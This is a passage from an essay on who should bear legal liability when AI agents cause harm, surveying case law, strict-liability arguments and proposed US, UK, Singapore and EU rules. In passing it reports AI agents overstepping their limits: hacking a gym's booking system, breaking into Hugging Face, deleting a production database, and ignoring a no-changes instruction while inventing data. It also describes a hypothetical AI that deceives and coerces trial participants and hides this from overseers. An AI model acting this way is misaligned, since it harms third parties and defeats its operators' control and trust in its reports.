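The best-known example is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund, pointing out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil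 Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. Moffatt had dealt with Air Canada, so any agreement between the airline and a supplier made no difference. The decision supports the operator view about as clearly as any ruling does, but it comes from a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved only a chatbot that gave information to a paying customer of the company that ran it.

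The Australian fitness-class booking that Axios reported is a harder case, because the person who allegedly lost a place had no dealings with the agent's user. The user was the operator, since he chose the task and would have benefited from the place. If his agent came with terms like Anthropic's, they would make him responsible for its actions as between him and the vendor. But neither the gym nor the displaced customer agreed to those terms, so either could pursue the vendor directly if the law gave them a claim.

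The contract might still determine who finally paid. If the gym won damages from the vendor, the vendor could use its indemnity to demand the money from the user. That would work only if a court enforced the indemnity and the user could afford to pay. He could probably pay for a missed class, but few individuals could reimburse a developer for a break-in at a large company.

Outsiders sometimes pursue the vendor directly. Amazon objected when a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity logged into customers' accounts at their request, and in March 2026 a US federal court temporarily blocked the agent. As PYMNTS explains, the customers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own. The case has gone to appeal. If the ruling stands, operators will not be able to authorise everything their agents do just by sharing their own passwords. A court has also let job applicants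 pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes candidate-screening software, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The rules of agency usually place responsibility on the operator, but in this case they exposed the vendor to claims.

People who aren't bound by a supplier's contract may still go uncompensated. Passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage had no contract with CrowdStrike, and sued it for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of new flights, hotel rooms and missed work. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law, overrides such claims. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Other passengers have sued Delta over refunds, so an operator can still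 face lawsuits when its supplier caused the original failure.

### Selling autonomy while assuming supervision

Critics of the operator view object most strongly to the way vendors rely on it. Vendors sell agents as systems that can work unsupervised, but write contracts that presume close supervision. Treude finds that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however many steps it took on its own. That made sense when a coding assistant suggested a line and a programmer accepted or rejected it, but it makes less sense when the agent plans a change, runs the commands and releases the result.

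Anthropic presents Claude Code as an agent that can work on its own once it has an objective, yet in its consumer terms it tells users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A user can check a paragraph before sending it, but by the time they can check a deletion, the data may be gone. To follow the advice literally, users would have to approve each risky command beforehand, giving up much of the autonomy they paid for. Even then, a person approving hundreds of commands may not read them all carefully.

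Customers may also not know what they have agreed to. According to Treude, vendors seldom mention these duties in the product itself, and many users see the terms only when they create an account. The judge in Delta's case could assume that two large companies had understood their contract, but that is harder to assume of a shop owner who clicked "accept". The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would restrict some of the waivers developers can write into their contracts.

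The vendors can reasonably reply that oversight appropriate to the task need not mean watching every step, and OpenAI's wording is closest to this position. A user can let an agent tidy a test folder unattended and still insist on approving anything that touches customer records. The vendor can't make that choice, because it doesn't know which database is live or what an hour without it would cost. The vendors also have a commercial reason to limit their liability, since a company that charges $20 a month cannot insure every customer against the loss of a business. Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer the service without those limits.

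The reply justifies a cap of some size much better than making users pay for the vendor's own mistakes. It also assumes that the product gives users working controls. OpenAI asks users to set "clear instructions and appropriate limits". Jason Lemkin clearly told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission, but Replit had built no way to enforce that instruction.

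## The view that the developer should pay regardless of fault

Supporters of strict liability for developers want the company that trained an agent's model to pay for the harm the agent does, however careful the company was. In the Australian fitness-class case, the gym would have to prove that the agent hacked its booking system and that the hack cost it money, but not that the developer made a mistake in training or testing.

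The best-known advocate is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes the risk from AI as a negative externality, meaning a harm that a business imposes on other people without paying for it. Governments can tax some externalities. A carbon tax works without anyone tracing specific damage to a specific emitter, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. Weil argues that nobody can say how much risk one AI training decision adds, but investigators can often trace an accident to a particular system and the companies behind it. Charging for the harm afterwards is therefore easier than taxing the risk beforehand.

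### What negligence leaves out

Under negligence law, a developer also pays for harm after it happens, but only if the injured party can name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this with a road accident. When someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably examine how a developer tested a model, but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that ran all the usual tests could escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

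This gap matters less when a developer has skipped an obvious precaution. OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which is the kind of omission that can support a negligence claim.

In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, Anthropic proposed a fault-based rule. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the harm. Weil replies that best practice may not be good enough, and quotes Anthropic's statement that AI safety is a young field whose best practices are "the subject of original scientific research". A developer that only has to match its competitors also has little reason to look for better methods, whereas one that pays for every accident gains from any precaution that costs less than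 the harm it prevents, including precautions not yet invented.

Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because judges do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

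Others think courts can handle these cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. An agent's mistakes are often less obvious. Engineers delete storage volumes every day, so a court can tell that a deletion was a mistake only by learning what the engineer wanted. Strict liability would still leave the court with technical questions, such as whether the model caused the loss.

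### Dynamite, tigers and AI models

Courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer law review article, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil argues that courts could put the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems in this category.

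Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers liable regardless of fault under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Usefulness matters because many American courts still use the older test for abnormally dangerous activities from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which weighs an activity's dangers against its value to the community. Supporters can answer that blasting is useful too, and builders still have to pay for the damage it causes. They can also answer the objection that AI is too widespread to count as uncommon by pointing out that only a few companies train the most powerful models, even though very many people use AI.

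The requirement of physical harm is harder to meet. PocketOS temporarily lost its bookings, and the intruders at Hugging Face took credentials and opened datasets. The doctrine might well cover an agent that shut down a hospital's equipment, but it would probably not help either company.

Calo predicts what courts will do under current law, but legislatures can change that law. Weil would prefer legislatures to act early. Companies can learn from a statute in advance what they will have to pay for, whereas courts can announce a rule only when a case reaches them.

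### Ohm's testimony and the CLAIM Act

On 30 September 2026 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He was testifying to a Senate subcommittee about attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also saw some use in existing law, because state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support civil claims. He considered criminal law weaker in some cases, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, preferred a narrower rule against reckless design and deployment.

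Ohm said the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Weil is less hopeful, and called for changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

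A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, so proof of careful testing would not be a defence.

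Two details largely determine how much a law of this kind helps victims. If the law covers only injury and property damage, a company that loses business because an agent broke into its systems may recover nothing. If a developer can reduce its payment by showing that the operator was careless, victims may have to sue both companies to be paid in full.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument for making the developer pay draws on the work of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accident.

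Developers often look like the party best able to prevent harm. They know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how those models fail. A developer that trains its model to stop before a destructive step protects every customer, while thousands of operators would each have to add their own safeguard. The Future of Life Institute argues that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, yet developers use contracts to push liability onto them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who is wary of expanding AI liability, grants in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that supporters of expanding it "have a point", and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should really bear all these risks.

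But the cheapest cost avoider changes from one accident to the next. For PocketOS, the cheapest precaution was probably the delay that Railway has since added to deletions through its API. The delay protects Railway's customers from mistakes by any model or by a tired engineer. Anthropic could train Claude to be warier of deleting things, but Claude would still often be unable to tell which disk mattered, and the extra caution would interrupt many harmless deletions.

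In the fitness-class case, by contrast, the user had little reason to expect hacking, and a developer that trains its model not to break into other people's systems protects every gym at once. Lior's view allows for both cases. According to Axios, she thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

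Defenders of strict liability could accept all this and still want the developer to pay first. The victim would get the money sooner, and the developer could then try to recover part of it from a careless hosting company or operator. This would help victims who can't afford to sue four companies, though the companies would still have to argue later over how much each should pay.

### Would operators become careless?

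If the developer always pays, an operator saves nothing by restricting a credential or keeping a backup, a problem economists call moral hazard. The problem would be worst if the rule covered the operator's own losses, because PocketOS could then have left its token unsecured and recovered its losses from Anthropic.

A rule that benefits only third parties avoids most of that, since operators would still bear the loss of their own data. Legislators can also keep operators liable for negligence. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does this by exempting deployers and end users from strict liability but keeping existing negligence law.

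Some of the problem would remain, because an operator that sends an agent to other companies' websites gets the benefit of the work, while the developer, with more money and no defence of reasonable care, is easier to sue. The developer could charge risky customers more or refuse to serve them, but to identify them it would have to monitor how customers used their agents, and many businesses would object to that.

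### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Supporters of strict liability recognise another weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the developer, one twice as large would cost it nothing extra. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue. Weil believes much of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from disasters of this size.

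The remedy Weil proposes is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would add them when an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. In Weil's example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough willing participants. It deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

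0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The example leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. Before deployment, the developer would expect to pay close to the full $2 billion only if a lawsuit like this one was almost certain. If the chance was one in ten, the expected payment would be $200 million, and the award would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

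Weil separately asks how many such "warning shots" to expect for every catastrophe. With 1,000 of them, punitive damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure. If that limit were $10 billion, punitive damages could cover a $10 trillion disaster with 1,000 warning shots but only a $100 billion disaster with 10. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if warning shots are rare, and says approval before release might then be needed as a backstop.

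American law would have to change a good deal to allow punitive damages of this kind. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that there is no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks courts have the power to make these changes, but that legislatures are more likely to make them.

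Weil concedes that nobody has a reliable way to produce the 0.2% figure. He replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, and must do so before the system has failed, whereas a jury has seen how it failed. That is a fair answer, but the size of the award depends directly on the estimate. If a jury is wrong by a factor of ten, an award that should be $2 billion becomes $20 billion or $200 million. The Hugging Face break-in is perhaps the nearest thing to a warning shot so far, and it is hard to imagine two juries agreeing on how much worse it might have been.

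Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large risk. When a reader raised this, Weil agreed that it was a danger and said punitive damages should depend heavily on whether precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one.

### Profits, insurance and small developers

Developers earn money from deployment and can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers by raising prices. According to Weil, making developers pay regardless of fault would slow AI development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down.

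Critics worry that making developers pay regardless of fault would keep some useful products off the market. Much of the value of a good model goes to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who benefit from a new drug. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Weil argues that governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, and regards freedom from liability as a poorly targeted subsidy. This is sound in principle, but it assumes that governments will get the subsidies roughly right.

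Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to do without it could not deploy its model. This would give a cautious outsider, the insurer, a say in the release. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that owes nothing for an accident has little reason to insure against it. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, writes that the opacity of AI models and their unpredictable failures complicate foreseeability and causation, which liability insurers rely on.

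US nuclear law offers a possible compromise. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Weil rejects this model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the largest risks. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

A small developer may be unable to pay a large award, so strict liability could leave the victim uncompensated. Compulsory insurance might keep small firms out of the market and leave it to a few large companies. The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids this by covering only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm must also be catastrophic, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage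 or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These thresholds protect small firms, but they would also exclude nearly all the harm agents have caused so far. The $100 million that Hugging Face has demanded from OpenAI, for example, is a tenth of the financial threshold.

### Models that anyone can download

The case for making the developer pay is weaker for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers and alter it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, suspend a customer or correct a fault for everyone. Once the developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold, and users can train the safeguards away. The developer may also earn nothing from those copies.

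Supporters of strict liability reply that the developer controlled the decision to publish and knew it could not be reversed. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from its model or any altered version. The foreseeability requirement is sensible, but it brings back much of the dispute that strict liability is meant to avoid, because the developer will say it could not foresee what a stranger would build.

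Liability could instead shift to deployers that change the system. In its summary of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee singles out deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system. This approach fits the case of a company that retrains a model to remove its safeguards better than that of a company that runs the model unchanged but gives it too much access.

Axios describes a harder case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The developer may never have heard of the business, and the cloud provider may only have rented out computers. The business chose the model, the task and the agent's access, so the argument for making it pay as the operator is unusually strong, if it has the money. Suing a developer based abroad may also be pointless. Weil acknowledges that judgments are hard to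 enforce against a company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred, and suggests treaties to address this.

Weil also concedes that liability cannot cover some of the risks of open release. Suppose Meta publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and OpenAI carelessly rushes out a product to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for the harm that product caused, even though Meta's release contributed to it. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be warranted.

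### The opposite proposal

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would protect some AI developers from lawsuits. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025), the bill applies when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. A developer would be immune if it published its key design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can and cannot do. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would override state-law claims covered by the immunity but preserve claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

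Lummis argues that current rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Calabresi's idea can also support this position. Unlike the developer, a doctor can examine the patient, and so may be able to catch a bad recommendation at a lower cost. The disclosures are meant to help the doctor recognize when to be suspicious.

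Advocates of strict liability can answer that a model card may show how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether it has made one about a particular patient. Immunity also gives a developer less reason to fix a weakness it has already disclosed. Lummis's supporters could reply that professionals will stop buying a tool if its mistakes keep embarrassing them. That is plausible when mistakes are discovered quickly, but less so when a missed diagnosis takes years to discover.

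The RISE Act would probably do little for companies whose agents write code and run servers. Most software engineers in the United States have no professional licence, and an agent that runs its own commands may give no advice for anyone to check. Disclosure about the model also has limited use when the danger lies elsewhere in the system. An engineer at PocketOS could have read everything Anthropic published about Claude without learning that the token in the file could delete a production volume.

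## The view that responsibility should follow fault and control

No single company made all the choices that led to the loss at PocketOS. On the view that responsibility should follow fault and control, each company is responsible for the part it controlled, and only if it handled that part badly. A developer that trained its model carefully would not be responsible for a host's poorly designed delete command, and the host could not use the model's mistake to excuse the command.

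Supporters think that making a careful company pay for harm caused by a careless one is unfair and gives the careless one little reason to improve. They can also say that courts already assign responsibility this way. In Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the lawyer David McIlwaine argues that English rules on contract, negligence and product liability can generally handle disputes about AI.

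### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Fault here usually means negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, failed to take enough care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose one of the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS sued everyone involved over the disruption to its business that Saturday.

The rental company's claim against Anthropic, the developer, would be the hardest to win. The two companies never dealt with each other, and courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. The rental company would also have to name something a careful developer would have done differently. One bad deletion proves little, because even a well-trained model will make some mistakes over millions of tasks. Test results showing that a developer knew its model often deleted things outside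 its task, and released it anyway, would be much better evidence. An expert would still have to show that different training would have prevented this deletion.

Cursor, the tool provider, advertised guardrails against destructive commands, so it is easier to say what care it had undertaken to provide. If it knew that a guardrail was broken and kept advertising it, it plausibly breached its duty of care. Causation is harder to establish, because a broken guardrail contributed to the harm only if a working one would have blocked a request to Railway's API and nobody at PocketOS had switched it off.

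Breach and causation look easiest to prove against Railway, the infrastructure provider. It already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion in its dashboard, so it could hardly argue that a delay was impractical, and the same delay on the API would have saved the volume. Railway has since added that delay, but the rental company probably could not use this to prove negligence. US federal courts exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The rental company had no contract with Railway either, so it would again have to establish a duty. Since Railway recovered the data, the damage would be limited to the disruption before then.

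PocketOS, the operator, had obligations to its customer, the rental company, though their contract may have capped those obligations. PocketOS didn't know what the token could do, which is a better excuse for leaving the token in a file than for keeping every copy of the data with one host.

Several of these companies could be at fault for the same loss, and a court would then have to divide it between them. If PocketOS sued, its own carelessness would also count. Under the English rule of contributory negligence, a court reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly to blame, but never to nothing. Pinsent Masons quotes a panel of English legal experts, who give the examples of a user who ignores an AI system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. Jason Lemkin kept using Replit's agent after catching it inventing data, so an English court might have reduced his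 damages a little. In many US states, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing.

### How much care is enough

The best-known formula for deciding whether someone took enough care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted the lines holding a row of barges. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, struck a tanker and sank. The barge owner's attendant, who could have called for help in time, had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the owner had to bear part of the loss, along with the tug's owner and the shipping line that had chartered the tug. A party is negligent, on Hand's test, if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

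B < P × L

Take an invented hosting company with 50,000 customers. Delaying every deletion by two days would cost it $200,000 a year. Each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing its data to an accidental deletion, and each loss comes to $100,000. The expected harm across all customers is:

50,000 × 1/10,000 × $100,000 = $500,000 a year

The host would save $200,000 by omitting the delay, while its customers would lose $500,000, so omitting it is negligent. For one customer, the same risk looks tiny:

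1/10,000 × $100,000 = $10 a year

No customer would pay an engineer to build a private delay to avoid a $10 risk, and a court applying the formula would not blame a customer for going without one. The host can protect all its customers for $4 each. When a safeguard costs about the same however many people it protects, the company that serves them all should usually provide it. Customers remain responsible for precautions that take almost no effort, such as deleting a token they no longer use. A customer whose records are worth $100 million faces a risk of $10,000 a year and should probably pay for an independent backup as well.

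This result assumes that the delay would prevent every loss. If it prevented fewer than 40% of them, it would cost more than it saved. The result also depends on how often customers lose data, which AI agents can change. Suppose that, before customers used agents, only one in 50,000 lost its data each year. The expected harm would have been $100,000, and the host could reasonably have omitted the delay. If agents make accidental deletions five times as common, omitting it becomes negligent, even though the host has not changed its code. A host that approved its design when only engineers used the API therefore has to reassess it.

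Judges can seldom measure these factors, as Hand conceded in a later case, and they tell most juries only to compare the defendant with a reasonable person. The formula still helps explain why two parties can owe very different amounts of care to prevent the same accident.

### Two American bills

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had already introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they were planning to. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which was written for people who break into computers on purpose. Murphy's press release, which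 Targeted News Service carried, had a headline threatening AI developers with prison if they did not put safety first.

The bill has separate liability tests for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

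The test for developers is much stricter, because carelessness is enough. Leading developers measure how well their models can hack, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability. Most cases against them would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is the question Hand's formula addresses. Roll Call reported that Hawley had described the plan as a rule against reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, since it normally means that someone saw a risk and took it anyway. The final wording will therefore matter a great deal, especially for executives who could go to prison.

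Under the tests as 葉 describes them, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend itself over the Hugging Face break-in, because it was measuring its models' hacking ability and had not run its monitors. The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class would probably be safe, because he seems not to have known that his agent might hack anything. PocketOS would gain little from the bill, because its agent used a valid token, which is hard to call hacking.

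Even Paul Ohm, who urged strict liability at the September hearing, would still require fault in most cases. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths connected with AI cyber incidents. For other losses, he suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The AI LEAD Act covers far more than hacking. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives claimants four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". But a claimant who blames the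 design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which brings back much of the weighing of costs and risks that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, so it would cover both Cursor and Anthropic. Railway would probably fall outside the bill because its delete command was ordinary software, although the definition of an AI system is loose enough that this could be disputed. The bill's rule for deployers that modify or misuse a system would not apply to PocketOS, because it did neither, so state law would continue to govern its handling of the token.

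The bill departs from the fault principle when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The deployer may then have to pay whatever the developer would have owed and try to recover it afterwards. This helps someone harmed by a foreign company's model, but a blameless deployer could end up paying for another company's mistake.

Developers could no longer rely on contract terms that waive a customer's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. A cap of $100 on the loss of someone's life savings would presumably fail, but the bill leaves courts to decide what is reasonable. It also counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule would not block such claims. A traveller who paid extra for another car after the PocketOS deletion could try to claim the difference. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the law would apply to any suit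 filed after enactment, whenever the harm occurred.

The bill would help companies much less. Two of its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face could bring a claim under the bill as drafted.

### England and Singapore

England has no statute on liability for AI. The nearest thing to a general account is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, as the statement is titled, was drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The final version was published on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The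 statement does not bind judges, but they have decided few cases on AI and may well rely on it.

The taskforce considers it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The phrase "and/or" leaves open how liability would be divided between the two. The taskforce thinks much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

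Control matters most in the taskforce's passage on misuse. It says a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have stopped the misuse. It adds that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. This reasoning suits a word processor better than an AI model, since the most general models are often also the best at hacking.

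English law sometimes imposes liability without fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, so it is liable if a contractor it hires treats them carelessly, even if it chose the contractor with care. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, group these duties with vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be the employee in such a case, but an engineer who uses one carelessly can be.

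Singapore's 2026 framework for agents, published by IMDA, is guidance and creates no liability. Its premise is that organisations and the people in them remain accountable for what their agents do. It assigns duties for preventing harm to leaders, product teams and security teams, and advises organisations to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers in their contracts. A small company will often be unable to negotiate such terms with a large developer.

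Such guidance can still affect a lawsuit, because courts often look at published recommendations when deciding what a reasonable company would have done. An operator that gave its agent full access to production would find that choice harder to defend because IMDA had recommended least privilege by default. The guidance also gives at least some protection to an operator that followed it.

### Product liability in the EU

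Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) examines differences in regulatory philosophy, including the EU's choice to legislate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so the directive covers AI models and the agents that companies build on them. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

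Control largely determines who pays, even though liability does not depend on carelessness. If a component is defective, its maker and the maker of the finished product are both liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a maker's liability. Makers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from things they still control, such as a faulty update or a missing security patch. This rule suits AI agents because tool providers can change them overnight.

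The directive gives claimants a good deal of help in proving a defect in an AI model, which would otherwise be very difficult. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers will probably use it often, since nobody yet knows how to find every flaw in a model before release.

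Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but its exclusions rule out most of what agents have destroyed so far. Property is excluded if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, while any professional use is enough to exclude data. If an agent ruined a laptop that a freelance photographer used for both work and family life, the photographer could claim for the laptop and the family pictures on it, but not for the wedding pictures that clients had ordered. A court might have to decide which pictures were professional.

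PocketOS could not claim under the directive, and neither could the online shop that lost its orders. Travellers who arrived to find no record of their bookings are individuals, but the directive also excludes purely financial loss. Its rules on evidence may be more useful as a model for other laws than as a remedy for lost databases.

### Responsibility that moves with autonomy

Cars are the most developed example of responsibility that changes with control. Engineers commonly use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within set limits, such as one city.

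Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for driving away from the person in the driver's seat when they no longer have to monitor it. Once a regulator has authorised a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, this person, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives while its self-driving feature is on. The company that holds the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. If the car signals the user to take over and allows enough time, responsibility returns to them when that time runs out. The user stays responsible throughout for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator takes on these duties for cars with no user-in-charge. The government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

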